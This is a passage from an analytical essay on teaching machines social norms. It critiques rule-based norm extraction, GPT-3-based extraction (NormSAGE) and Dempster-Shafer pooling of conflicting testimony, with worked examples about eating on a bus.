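Felka (2021), in *‘Boys Don’t Cry’*, thinks the sentence means only the generalisation about boys, and that hearers infer the rule from the conversation, much as they infer "you need not" from "you may". Her evidence is that hearers do the same with sentences that rival accounts don't cover. A senior designer who tells a junior one that "family homes are warm and cosy" is correcting his sparse plans, but Leslie's account doesn't cover this example, because a family home is not a social role with ideals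 of the kind Leslie describes. Cohen can explain it, because his analysis applies to any generic. But a mother who tells her crying son that "none of the other boys is crying" is telling him to stop, and neither account covers her sentence, because it isn't a generic.

Felka's account covers the most cases. It has more to explain when the speaker knows the generalisation is false, as with the slogan about drunk driving, because he would be asserting something he does not believe in order to convey the rule. "Most boys don't cry" is also awkward for the account. Leslie notes that this sentence is hard to hear as a rule, though it also points to what other boys do. She admits her own gloss on "boy" does not explain this either.

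The dispute affects where a programmer should look for the rule. If Leslie is right, the dictionary could give "boy" two meanings, and the parser can already keep both open. But her own experience on a student bus shows how hard it would be to list such nouns in advance. Her driver, stuck behind a colleague who was waiting patiently for a gap in the traffic, shouted that the man was no bus driver, because bus drivers do what it takes to get students to class on time. Few dictionaries would include that ideal under "bus driver". If Cohen is right, the parser could produce two structures for each generic, but the program would still need a way to choose between them. If Felka is right, the program needs information about who is speaking to whom and what the hearer is doing at the time.

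Felka's examples also raise doubts about sentences that the existing rules seem to handle. The rules store "People never eat on the bus" as a frequency because "never" is a frequency word, but the sentence is a rebuke when someone says it to a passenger who is unwrapping a sandwich.

Grammar gives some clues about whether a sentence states a rule or reports what people do. Leslie thinks that "a boy doesn't cry", with "a" and a singular noun, can only state the rule, and that "a boy cries" sounds odd as a report. Knobe (2024), in *In What Sense are Generics Normative?*, uses the same form in his example, "A teacher tries to help her students", which someone might say to a teacher who has just insulted a student. So when the noun names a social role, "a" is reasonable evidence of a rule, and "most" or "often" is evidence of a report.

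Even a clearly stated rule may express only the speaker's own view. Leslie imagines a parent who tells a daughter that "girls don't back down" because the parent rejects the usual ideal of girlhood. A learner that recorded this as the community's norm would store the opposite of the norm the community holds.

If nothing in the sentence or the situation settles the matter, the norm frame has no good way to store a generic, because it requires an evaluation or a prevalence and a bare generic doesn't reliably supply either. Guessing "often" is risky because, as Leslie points out, "ducks lay eggs" is true although most ducks, including males and immature females, don't. Guessing "obligatory" would turn "girls wear pink" from a description into a duty. Human listeners do sometimes make that inference. Rhodes and colleagues report that people, especially children, take such a sentence to mean that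 many girls wear pink, that girls are born preferring it, and that they are supposed to wear it.

In experiments, children learned about an invented people called Zarpies from a picture book. Those who heard the generic sentence "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" were more inclined to see such traits as inborn and fixed than those who heard "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". A machine that closely imitated human listeners would therefore pick up stereotypes as well as rules. It would be safer for the machine to store a generic sentence without interpreting it and ask the speaker what they meant.

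### How well the rules worked

In their first experiment, Olson and Forbus tested whether the rules could recognise sentences that teach norms. They used 100 such sentences, half about what one should do and half about what people do, and 135 others. Some of the others came from simplified Wikipedia articles on subjects such as mathematics and Immanuel Kant. The rest were small stories written to resemble the norm sentences, such as "Karli yelled in the library", which resembles "You should not yell in the library".

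The rules built frames for all 100 norm sentences, a recall of 1.0. They also built frames for 4 of the other 135 sentences, which gives a precision of 0.96 (100 of 104). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98.

These figures come from sentences chosen to suit the rules. The researchers wrote some of the norm sentences themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and websites, making sure every modal and frequency pattern appeared. They did not test the rules on a separate set of sentences from other writers. The experiment shows that the rules work on the patterns they were built for, but not how often people teach norms in those patterns. The researchers also counted a success whenever a rule fired on a norm sentence, whether or not the frame was right, and left the stored values to a second experiment.

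Precision also depends on how common norm sentences are. Here they made up more than 40 per cent of the total. If only 100 of 10,000 sentences taught norms, and the rules again mistook about 3 per cent of the others for norms, there would be some 290 false alarms alongside the 100 real norms, and precision would drop to about 25 per cent. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, since some of the 135 sentences were written to look like norms. Even so, these rules are better suited to a system that people teach deliberately than to one that processes everything it hears.

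### The 2025 version

By 2025, the norm frame had changed. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), a dissertation at Northwestern University, gives it slots for behaviour, context and evaluation, but none for prevalence. Olson notes in a footnote that one could add other slots, and that the earlier work had considered one for prevalence. The change fits Olson's new definition of a norm as an evaluative judgement of a behaviour, but the frame as defined cannot represent "people often run in the park".

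In exchange, behaviours and contexts can be far more detailed. The earlier frame held one kind of action and one kind of place. The new one can represent "Do not cook peppers with a plastic spatula" as an act of cooking, done to peppers, with a spatula made of plastic. Olson wants speakers to be able to add such details over several sentences. In his example, the speaker, Karli, has a newborn son who is sensitive to smells. She later says that she's fine with the cooking if he is asleep. Olson adds "Karli's son is sleeping" to the context slot and interprets the frame as permitting the cooking at those times.

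But the evaluation in that frame is still "impermissible", and by his definition the context slot specifies when the norm applies. On that reading, the frame forbids the spatula while the baby sleeps but not when the baby is awake, which is the reverse of what Karli said. An exception needs a separate frame with its own evaluation.

Olson wrote roughly fifty rules for this version and tested it on 105 short sentences, 50 of which taught norms. The rules recognised 48 of the 50 and correctly ignored 53 of the other 55, so precision, recall and F1 score were all 0.96. He then inspected the 48 frames by hand and judged all of them correct. This check was more demanding than the one in the first experiment, though Olson was judging the output of his own rules.

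The two false alarms were "Jack was reading on the airplane" and "Jack was sleeping in the elevator". Olson suspects that "was" led the parser to build a nested structure that triggered the wrong rule. That can't be the full explanation, because "Karli was reading in the library" and "Jill was talking in the elevator" also contain "was" and correctly triggered no rule. Small changes of verb or place were enough to change the outcome.

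The cause of the two misses, "You can play songs at concerts" and "You can fart in the bathroom", is clearer. NextKB makes finer distinctions than the type constraints can settle. For example, "eat" might mean `EatingEvent` or `HavingAMeal`, and both are human actions. Olson therefore scored some concepts by hand (20 for having a meal, 1 for eating), and the parser ranks the higher-scoring concept first. To see what the scores contribute, he switched them off in an ablation study.

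| | Norm sentences recognised | Frames with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| With scores | 96% | 100% |
| Without scores | 100% | Below 100% |

The scores made the parser reject the correct reading of two sentences but kept the meanings of the rest correct. Olson could not say how far accuracy fell without them, because the parser's choice of meaning then varied from run to run. The perfect result for meaning therefore depends on hand-set scores, and a new vocabulary would need new ones. Olson calls the scores arbitrary and suggests learning them from examples or having the system ask the speaker.

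The test doesn't measure whether the system can tell habits from rules, because none of the 105 sentences is a generic or describes how often people do something. The sentences without norms are all short reports about individuals, such as "Timmy stole a toy". Olson also acknowledges that the system's rules treat every norm as applying to everyone. If someone says "Karli should not eat in the library", the system drops Karli and stores a general ban on eating there.

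### Extraction with a language model

Hand-written rules fail on wordings that nobody anticipated, but a language model can accept any wording and even suggest norms that nobody has stated. In *NormSAGE*, Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to extract norms from conversations in English and Chinese, many of them from television comedies and dramas. They gave the model five lines of dialogue at a time and asked which norms were involved.

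In one scene from the sitcom *Citizen Khan*, Mr Khan blusters at a man called Dave and barely lets him speak. The system proposed the norm that it is important to listen to others and give them a chance to speak. Nobody in the scene states this norm, and Mr Khan violates it, so Olson and Forbus's rules would have produced no norm to store.

Because GPT-3 can also make up norms, Fung and colleagues had it check its own answers. They asked it whether each candidate was a "correct/acceptable social norm" and discarded any with a probability of "yes" below 0.7. Then they asked whether the conversation supported the norm, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it, and dropped candidates that were probably irrelevant. The process yielded more than 20,500 distinct norms.

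Crowd workers rated the output for 100 English dialogues. The full system, which also prompted GPT-3 to give its norms a fixed structure or to take the culture into account, averaged 4.6 out of 5 for correctness, against 2.8 for GPT-3 without these additions. On 100 candidate norms, half of them incorrect according to human judges, the correctness check was right only 81 per cent of the time. A much smaller model scored 82 per cent, and Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 was biased towards its own wording.

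These ratings can't be compared with an F1 score of 0.98, because the tasks are too different. Olson and Forbus tested whether a program could recognise a simple lesson, whereas Fung and colleagues asked whether people liked the norms that a program drew from a scene. GPT-3 is also an old model, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of newer models.

A better model would not by itself stop the system from mixing habits with rules, because the problem lies in how the system stores its results. It stores each norm as an English sentence, without separately recording how common the behavior is and whether people approve of it. Fung and colleagues print one example about approval, that in India it is considered polite to offer guests food and drink even if they decline, and another about habit, that Americans commonly have a light lunch. The system stores both as norms. A third example,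 that in British culture it is "normal" for a bride and groom to meet before the wedding, could be about either.

The correctness check doesn't separate what is common from what is acceptable. A model asked whether a light lunch is a "correct/acceptable social norm" could answer yes either because Americans eat light lunches or because nobody minds if they do.

The two methods could be combined. Fung and colleagues found that prompting for structure or cultural detail raised the rating for well-formed norms from 2.8 to 4.5. A designer could ask a model to fill in a norm frame, with separate questions about what people do and what they approve of, and let it leave a slot blank when the speaker gives no evidence for it. The model should also quote the words behind each entry, so that readers can tell whether "impermissible" came from the speaker or from the model's training.

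## Combining teachings that disagree

Quoting the words behind each entry lets a reader check a single teaching. The system still has to decide what to conclude when two people teach opposite things about the same behaviour in the same place. Olson and Forbus keep every teaching as evidence attached to the norm frame, and combine the evidence when somebody asks a question. They do this with Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster introduced in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in a book of 1976. (Sarathy and colleagues had already used the theory for norms gathered through questionnaires.)

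### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts with a list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is correct. For the evaluation of a behaviour, the answers are obligatory, optional and impermissible. Each source of evidence distributes a total *mass* of 1 over sets of these answers. Mass on the set {optional} supports that answer alone. Mass on {obligatory, optional} supports the pair without favouring either, and mass on all three favours none of them, so it represents ignorance.

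The child who saw somebody throw peanut shells on the restaurant floor without anyone objecting had this kind of evidence. She might assign 0.6 to {obligatory, optional} and the remaining 0.4 to the full set.

Two numbers summarise the support for any set of answers A:

- **Belief**, Bel(A), is the total mass on A and on sets that lie wholly inside A.
- **Plausibility**, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets that share at least one answer with A. It equals 1 − Bel(not A).

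Belief in A is the total weight of evidence that implies A, and plausibility is the total weight of evidence that does not rule A out. For the child, "permissible" (obligatory or optional) has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, while "impermissible" has 0 and 0.4. "Optional" on its own has 0 and 1, because she has no evidence for or against it in particular.

To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other, and gives the product to the answers that the two sets have in common:

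m₁₂(C) = (sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs with A ∩ B = C) / (1 − K)

Some pairs have nothing in common, as when one source supports "optional" and the other "impermissible". K is the sum of the products for these pairs and measures how much the sources conflict. The rule discards this mass and divides the rest by 1 − K so that the total is 1 again. The learner can combine the sources in any order and get the same result.

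### Five opinions about eating on the bus

Olson and Forbus illustrate the rule with five teachings about eating on the bus. A driver says one may do it, which the system stores as "optional". The next day, a close friend says one should not (impermissible), and a second friend gives a plain order not to (impermissible). A stranger then says one should (obligatory), and a sign on the bus says one can (optional). The system puts a mass of 0.9 on each speaker's answer and leaves 0.1 on the full set, because trust in a speaker is never complete.

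The driver and the first friend give these products:

| | Friend: impermissible (0.9) | Friend: uncommitted (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver: optional (0.9)** | Contradiction, 0.81 | Optional, 0.09 |
| **Driver: uncommitted (0.1)** | Impermissible, 0.09 | Uncommitted, 0.01 |

Discarding the contradictory mass of 0.81 and dividing the remaining masses by 0.19 gives 0.474 each for optional and impermissible, with 0.053 uncommitted. Repeating this step for the other three teachings gives the following values.

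| After hearing | Optional | Impermissible | Obligatory | Uncommitted | Permissible (belief to plausibility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 to 1.000 |
| First friend | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.474 to 0.526 |
| Second friend | 0.083 | 0.908 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.083 to 0.092 |
| Stranger | 0.076 | 0.839 | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.153 to 0.161 |
| Sign | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.519 to 0.524 |

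The final interval for "obligatory" therefore runs from 0.043 to 0.048. Olson and Forbus mistakenly print 0.043, the lower end, as the upper end, but this doesn't affect their argument.

The system counts a norm as believed when the midpoint between belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. After the second friend speaks, the midpoint for "impermissible" is 0.913, so the system believes that eating is forbidden on the word of two people against one. A lead of 100 people to 99 would also be enough, because opposing statements cancel and only the size of the lead matters. If the designers trusted speakers less and gave each a mass of 0.6, the system would need a lead of three in a large crowd. A split of 103 to 100 would then still be enough, though few people would say that a town so evenly divided disapproves of eating on the bus.

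The final interval for "permissible" is also misleadingly narrow, given that the speakers are split almost evenly. It is 0.005 wide, compared with 0.1 after the driver alone, and Olson and Forbus describe the system as growing more confident as it hears more. The interval is narrow because little mass remains uncommitted, and the rule has discarded 99.8 per cent of the original mass as conflict. Someone who saw only the final numbers could not tell how much the speakers had contradicted one another.

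Despite the disagreement, one conclusion passes the threshold. Eating is "omissible", meaning either optional or impermissible, with a belief of 0.952. This is sensible, since everyone except the stranger implied that a passenger need not eat, and it matches the evaluation in Olson and Forbus's own bus frame. A system designed to avoid giving offence can act on this conclusion by not eating.

Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent, which is doubtful here. The driver and the sign probably both express the bus company's policy. If the system treated them as one source, it would stop at the values in the stranger's row, with a belief of 0.15 that eating is permissible instead of 0.52.

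The system combines reports of frequency in the same way, with five possible answers instead of three, and the rule ignores their order. If one passenger reports that people "sometimes" eat on the bus and another that they "often" do, the conflict is 0.81, the same as between "never" and "continuously". Yet two accurate witnesses could easily answer "sometimes" and "often" after riding on different days.

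### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each answer, then raises or lowers it according to how likely each speaker's words would be if that answer were correct. Olson and Forbus prefer Dempster-Shafer theory because it represents ignorance directly and needs no priors. They don't see where priors for norms would come from. In his dissertation, Olson objects to the usual remedy, giving every answer the same prior, because ignorance about three answers is not evidence that they are equally likely. He adds that if the evidence gives a one in three chance that a person thinks shoes are obligatory, probability theory requires a two in three chance that the person doesn't, even if no evidence supports that.

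A Bayesian can reply that the two in three is only what is left of the total probability and need not reflect evidence for anything. The learner can distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence by looking at how far a new observation would move its probabilities. Someone who has never seen a particular coin tossed and someone who has seen it land heads 500 times in 1,000 may both give heads a probability of one half, but ten heads in a row should move the first person's estimate much more than the second's.

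The prior also matters little in the bus example. Suppose a Bayesian starts with equal probabilities and assumes a speaker is ten times as likely to name the correct status as to name either of the others. After the five teachings, the weights are 10 for obligatory and 100 each for optional and impermissible, which gives probabilities of 0.048, 0.476 and 0.476. Dempster-Shafer, which is said to need no prior, gives almost exactly the same results because Dempster's rule multiplies the sources' plausibilities for each single answer, just as a Bayesian multiplies likelihoods. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that their system comes close to ordinary probability theory when each speaker names a single status.

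Dempster-Shafer theory is more convenient for a vague statement such as "you don't have to wear shoes", because the learner can put mass on the pair {optional, impermissible} without dividing it between them. It also needs only one number for each speaker, whereas a Bayesian must specify what an unreliable speaker is likely to say. But this convenience does not justify the conclusion drawn from two friends against one driver. The Bayesian just described would reach the same conclusion, with a probability of 0.901, because both methods assume that the group has one correct answer and that anyone who names another is wrong.

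### Zadeh's doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors examine the same patient. One is 99 per cent sure of meningitis and the other 99 per cent sure of concussion, and each allows a 1 per cent chance of a brain tumour. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025), a paper in favour of a rival theory, shows the calculation. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict K is the remaining 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − K gives 1, so under the rule the patient certainly has the disease that both doctors thought very unlikely.

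*DSmT*, which also promotes a different rule, repeats the example and discusses Haenni's reply that it is misleading. The paper objects that he solved a modified version of the problem rather than the original. Part of the dispute is about whether the premises make sense. If both doctors are completely reliable, each has ruled out the other's diagnosis, and the tumour is the only possibility left. That answer looks absurd because nobody would still consider both doctors completely reliable after such a sharp disagreement. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) similarly says that the rule "simply gets rid of contradiction" and gives strange results when its assumption of reliable sources is false.

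That paper describes two remedies. An analyst can discount each source before combining them, by moving some of its mass to the full set, or skip the division by 1 − K, which leaves the conflicting mass visible in the result. According to *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, defenders of the rule often advise checking the level of conflict before trusting the result.

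The bus system discounts its sources, since each speaker leaves 0.1 of the mass uncommitted. Its speakers also never put a small amount of mass on a third answer, so Zadeh's result can't arise in the same form. But the rule still discards the contradiction between speakers, so the interval can be narrow even when they are split.

Reporting K, the total conflict, alongside the answer would warn users that the speakers disagree, but it wouldn't show how evenly they are divided. With masses of 0.9, K is 0.89 for two voices against one, 0.90 for nine against one, and about 0.90 for one dissenter among a thousand people. K depends mainly on the number of dissenters, so it is a poor guide to their share of the group.

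### What Experiment Two tested

In their second experiment, Olson and Forbus tested whether the system learned the beliefs it was taught. They gave it the 100 norm sentences from the first experiment, then asked it questions such as "What is your evaluation of walking in the hallway?" It correctly answered all 47 questions about evaluation and all 47 about frequency.

The result shows that, on these sentences, the system can read a lesson, store it, and retrieve it to answer a question, but it is little evidence of how well the system handles disagreement. A single sentence gives its answer a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1, for a midpoint of 0.95, so one lesson passes the threshold. With 50 sentences and 47 questions of each type, at least 44 of the 47 norms must have rested on one sentence each, so Dempster's rule can have mattered for at most three norms of each type.

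One pair of sentences did conflict, with one calling eating in the kitchen optional and the other calling it obligatory. The expected answer was "permissible", and the rule gives that answer a belief of 0.947 and a plausibility of 1, so the system passes. The answer is reasonable, but this kind of disagreement is easy to resolve because both speakers agree that one may eat there. A harder test would have used several speakers who directly contradicted one another, as in the bus example, and compared the system's conclusion with what people conclude from the same statements.

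The system also processed the questions with the same rules as the lessons. If it misread a word the same way in both, such as by storing "run" under the wrong concept, it could still find its record and give the expected answer. The experiment therefore tests consistency more than understanding. The researchers said explicitly that they were testing only whether the beliefs matched the sentences, not whether the beliefs were desirable.

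### Olson's repairs

In his dissertation, Olson develops the approach into a theory of *deontic belief functions* for estimating what a population believes from what its members say. His main example is an invented island people, the Flarps. Karli, an islander, whispers to a visitor in the library that "you don't have to wear shoes in public". Later a barista named Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on his shoes.

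People speak freely in the library, so the visitor trusts Karli's statement at 0.9 and assigns that mass to {optional, impermissible}. Demarcus was under pressure, so the visitor assigns only 0.3 to "obligatory" based on his outburst. The conflict between the two is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Dividing by the remaining 0.73 gives "omissible" a belief of 0.863 and a plausibility of 0.959. The midpoint is 0.911, so the visitor concludes that the Flarps don't require shoes.

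That conclusion depends heavily on the figure for Demarcus. If the visitor had trusted him at 0.4 instead of 0.3, the midpoint would have been 0.891, just below the threshold. People probably can't judge a stranger's sincerity that precisely.

Hearers can't observe what a speaker really thinks, and they can't fully rely on the speaker's conduct either, since Demarcus might think that shoes are obligatory and still go barefoot. Olson's "As Reliable as Me" hypothesis is that the hearer should ask, "How often would I say what I really think in that situation?", and use the answer as an estimate of the speaker's reliability. Most people would be less frank after a scolding than in a quiet library, so this method ranks Karli and Demarcus in the right order.

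The hypothesis works less well when speaker and hearer differ. A blunt person will overrate the sincerity of a timid one, and a visitor may not know which opinions are dangerous to express on the island. Olson admits that a machine has a further problem, because it has never hidden its opinions from a boss. He suggests giving machines needs and desires like ours, but leaves the question open. When he later ran the theory on a computer, he set every speaker's reliability to 0.9, so nobody has yet tested the hypothesis in his system.

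#### Six requirements

Olson sets out the conditions that he thinks any method of pooling testimony should meet:

- The method should look for what the speakers' claims have in common, so that agreement strengthens a claim and disagreement weakens it.
- The order in which the learner combines the testimony should not matter.
- The way in which the learner groups the testimony should not matter.
- Counting the same piece of testimony again should change nothing.
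- No speaker should be able to cancel out another completely.
- The learner should never end up believing two incompatible claims, such as that shoes are both obligatory and optional.

Dempster's rule meets the first three but fails the next two. If the system combines the driver's permission with itself, belief in "optional" rises from 0.90 to 0.99, although the driver has said nothing new. To prevent this, Olson's modified rule tracks which testimonies have gone into each result. If one result includes all the testimony in the other, the rule keeps the fuller one. If the two share no testimony, it combines them by Dempster's rule.

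When two results share only some of their evidence, the modified rule gives no answer. Suppose one robot has heard Karli and Demarcus, and another has heard Demarcus and Jan. They cannot pool their conclusions, because Demarcus's testimony would count twice. Olson thinks some function could separate the evidence again. It would be simpler for the robots to exchange the original testimonies, if they have kept them, and combine each one once.

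The protection against repetition covers only a single act of speech, so if Karli says the same thing again the next day, the system treats it as new evidence. Olson recognises that one person could flood the system this way, and suggests counting only each speaker's most recent statement. This would not solve the problem of hearsay, because ten passengers who all repeat what one driver told them would still count as ten sources.

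One speaker can cancel out another only if the hearer trusts the first completely. If the visitor gave Karli's statement a mass of 1, Demarcus's claim would have nothing in common with it and would vanish. Olson therefore requires the hearer to keep some doubt about every speaker. When a source has left no mass on the full set, his rule moves a small amount there before combining the sources.

Olson says that leaving some belief uncommitted also fixes cases like Zadeh's. He allows any amount above zero, but whether the fix works depends on the amount. If each doctor leaves 10 per cent uncommitted, belief in the tumour falls to 0.01, and meningitis and concussion get 0.47 each. If each leaves only 0.01 per cent, the tumour is still the leading diagnosis at 0.34, with the other two at 0.33 each.

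To meet the final requirement, the threshold for belief only has to be above 0.5, and the system uses 0.9. The midpoint for a claim is above 0.5 exactly when belief in the claim exceeds belief in its negation. If two claims are incompatible, each implies the other's negation, so for both midpoints to be above 0.5, each claim would need a higher belief than the other, which is impossible.

### One speaker who changes their mind

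The order of teachings should matter when they all come from one person. If a friend said "Do not help me cook" weeks ago and now says "Help me cook these vegetables", averaging the two statements would be a mistake, because the friend has changed their mind or is making an exception. Olson handles such cases with a separate theory, the *defeasible deontic inheritance calculus*. "Defeasible" means the system draws a conclusion by default and withdraws it if a later statement conflicts with it.

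The calculus combines this with an inheritance principle from deontic logic. If doing p always involves doing q, an obligation to do p implies an obligation to do q. Obligations therefore pass from specific acts up to general ones, so someone who must cook vegetables must cook. Prohibitions pass from general acts down to specific ones. For example, someone who must not cook vegetables must not cook peppers.

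In Olson's example, a speaker first says "Do not cook vegetables". The system infers that the speaker also forbids cooking peppers and helping to cook vegetables. The speaker later says "You must help me cook vegetables". The system records this as an exception and leaves the original rule unchanged. The exception overrides the prohibition on helping, but cooking peppers is still forbidden for anyone who isn't helping.

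The result changes if the speaker reverses the two statements. After "You must help me cook vegetables", the statement "Do not cook vegetables" cancels the whole obligation, because the ban also covers helping.

Computer scientists who build systems of interacting agents often resolve such conflicts by preferring the more recent rule, the more specific rule, or the rule from the higher authority. Olson argues that for a single speaker, only recency is needed. Suppose someone says "You must cook on Monday" and "Helping cook in the morning is optional". These rules don't conflict, because a person can fulfil the duty to cook without helping anyone, even though the specific permission seems to override the general obligation.

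Preferring the latest statement can go wrong when a general rule follows a specific one. Suppose a host tells a guest "You may cook eggs for breakfast", and a week later says "Don't cook in my kitchen". Under the calculus, the later statement overrides the permission to cook eggs. The host may have meant that, or may have been thinking of dinner and forgotten about the eggs, so a careful guest would ask.

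Inheritance also produces some odd answers. In the vegetable example, the system concludes that cooking vegetables is now obligatory, because helping to cook them is one way of cooking them. The conclusion follows from the principle, but a guest who asked "Should I cook vegetables?" and heard "yes" might start a dish of their own, which the speaker still forbids.

Olson doesn't apply inheritance to whole populations. A society may condemn harm and know that war involves harm, yet accept war, because people don't always draw the conclusions their principles imply. The same is true of individuals, so it is unclear why the calculus should assume that one speaker is more consistent than a group. Olson might reply that the conclusions are only defaults, which the speaker can correct, but the speaker can do so only after finding out what the system has inferred.

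He says the two theories will have to be combined, but leaves this for future work. A natural way would be to use the calculus to work out what each speaker currently thinks, then pool one opinion per speaker. This would also stop anyone from gaining influence by repetition. The designer would still have to decide whether to pool only what speakers said or also what the calculus inferred from it.

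### When a community is divided

In the theory of deontic belief functions, disagreement is a reason for uncertainty. Olson infers the Flarps' norm from Karli's remark using four premises: she speaks freely in the library, she said that shoes are omissible, a belief of a member is a belief of the group, and she is a Flarp. Only the first premise has a probability. When Karli and Demarcus disagree, the theory rules out that both are reliable members of the same population.

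Karli and Demarcus may both be sincere, and the Flarps may disagree about shoes. The weak premise is that a member's belief is the group's belief, and evidence of Karli's honesty doesn't support it. If half the island agrees with her and half with Demarcus, there is no single Flarp belief about shoes of the kind the theory is meant to find.

Equal numbers can mean that a group is evenly split over a norm or that two norms are equally likely to hold, but these cases respond very differently to new evidence. At the end of the bus example, "optional" and "impermissible" both have a midpoint of 0.476. If a sixth speaker says that one should not eat on the bus, the midpoint for "impermissible" jumps to 0.902, and the system now treats eating as forbidden, although only three of the six speakers said so. If the numbers had described a divided group, one more speaker would have changed them only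 slightly.

The alternative is to estimate what share of the group holds each view. A Bayesian can do this by treating every possible division of opinion as equally likely at first, then updating on what each speaker says. For simplicity, this assumes that the speakers are sincere and a fair sample of the passengers. The table compares the two methods on the same testimony.

| Testimony | Dempster's rule: belief in "impermissible" | Estimated share who think it impermissible |
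|---|---|---|
| One optional, two impermissible | 0.908 | 50% |
| All five speakers | 0.476 | 37.5% |
| Five speakers plus one more "impermissible" | 0.902 | 44% |

Once the driver and the two friends are included, this method puts the chance that most passengers think eating is impermissible at exactly one half. Olson and Forbus's system would already have reported a prohibition.

Estimating shares also separates the learner's uncertainty from disagreement among the passengers. With five speakers, the estimate of 37.5 per cent has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With 500 speakers who disagree in the same proportions, the estimate is 40 per cent with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The larger sample makes the learner much more certain that the passengers disagree.

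Dempster's rule handles those 500 speakers badly. A hundred of them say that eating is obligatory, but belief in that answer falls to practically zero because each of the other two answers has a hundred more speakers behind it. Since the belief is not exactly zero, the result meets Olson's requirement that no speaker should cancel out another, but it hardly serves his reason for the requirement, which was that the learner should not ignore anyone.

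Olson rejects counting opinions because people sometimes lie about what they think. For example, a meat-eater who feels no remorse may say that eating animals is wrong when dining with vegans. But insincerity only makes it harder to estimate how many people hold each opinion, and a learner can allow for it by giving less weight to statements made under pressure. Demarcus's outburst would then be weak evidence about one Flarp's opinion.

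Treating disagreement as uncertainty makes sense when there is a single fact to learn. The bus company either has a rule against eating or does not, so if passengers disagree about that, some of them are mistaken. Dempster's rule is a reasonable tool for such a question if the sources are independent. Approval is different because it can vary from passenger to passenger. According to Bicchieri, a social norm exists only if enough people hold certain expectations, so a learner needs to know how many do.

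Sometimes the disagreement comes from a missing detail. If the driver was talking about a short trip and the friends about an overnight coach, the system should record two contexts with a clear norm in each. Or opinion may differ between subgroups, such as commuters and tourists. Olson suggests using his theory to compare subpopulations, and his software makes this fairly easy because it stores each person's testimony separately and builds groups out of individuals. Five speakers are too few to reveal such a pattern, so the system would need either more testimony or a follow-up question about which trip each speaker had in mind.

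He also warns that the theory could lead to prejudice, because it attributes the group's estimated belief to every member, including people who have said nothing. Recording what share of the group holds the belief lessens the problem. If the system has recorded that about two in five passengers object to eating, it has no good reason to assume that the person in the next seat does.

When a community is divided, it is therefore better to store the share of people who hold each view, with a separate measure of how much evidence supports those figures. The norm frame would need an evaluation slot that can hold three shares instead of one status. The system could still settle on a single answer when it has to act, for example by avoiding anything a sizeable minority objects to. If someone asked about eating on the bus, it could tell them that the passengers disagree.

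## Learning norms from collections of human judgements

To estimate what share of a group holds each view, a learner needs more answers than a handful of passengers will volunteer. Researchers can collect them by asking many people in writing, then train a model on the replies. This avoids some of the parsing problems described earlier, because the researchers choose the questions and the form of the answers. But the model can learn only the distinctions made in the questions, so it will learn little about how common a behaviour is unless someone asks.

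### Questions about a pictured scene

In 2017, Sarathy and colleagues presented an early model that learned norms for particular settings from questionnaires and used Dempster-Shafer theory to represent uncertainty about them. Malle, a member of that group, later made questionnaires the first step in a method for teaching norms to robots.

In the first study Malle and colleagues report, 80 people recruited online each saw pictures of four places, such as a library or a beach. They had a minute per picture to type everything that one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other version, "not allowed to do here". The researchers took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

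The follow-up, the experiment with 100 people described earlier, showed the same difference. More than 90 per cent of people accepted a prescription that others had written for the scene in front of them, and about half accepted one written for another scene. Between 70 and 82 per cent accepted a prohibition, whichever scene it was written for. A robot that moves from the library to the beach therefore needs a new list of things to do, but can keep many of its prohibitions.

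Malle and colleagues call the resulting collection a starting norm base. They picture it as a cube whose three edges are contexts, actions and the strength of the demand. One cell might hold the norm that people should be quiet in a patient's room. People then correct the robot in a "Norm Learning Game". A teacher might tell the robot that it is at the front desk and has to take Ms Jones her medication, and the robot proposes a series of actions. The teacher can correct the robot if it misidentifies where it is, add a missing norm or change how strongly a norm applies. Because the game takes place in text or virtual reality, the robot can break rules without harming anyone. This is useful for teaching prohibitions, which are hard to learn by watching people who obey them. When the researchers described the method in 2020, they had not yet tested it in full.

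The cube leaves out the extent to which people obey a norm, although the researchers' definition includes it. A robot using this norm base would have a rule to be quiet in a patient's room, but no information about whether visitors usually are quiet there.

### Rules of thumb

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected judgements on a much larger scale. It started with 104,000 one-sentence situations, most of them from short stories and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The rest were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, one to five for each situation, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old.

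One of the situations is "Punching a friend who stole from me". One of its rules is that it is OK to want revenge, and another is "It is unacceptable to injure a person". A worker splits this second rule into an action, injuring a person, and a judgement, that it is unacceptable, then answers multiple-choice questions about attributes such as legality and whether the rule is about morality or only good advice. Three of the attributes bear most directly on approval.

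| Attribute | What the worker decides | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgement | How good or bad the action is according to the rule | "Very bad" to "very good", with "expected / OK" in the middle |
| Agreement | What portion of people probably share that judgement | Under 1% to over 90% |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure the worker, or people they know, feel about the action | Strong pressure against to strong pressure for |

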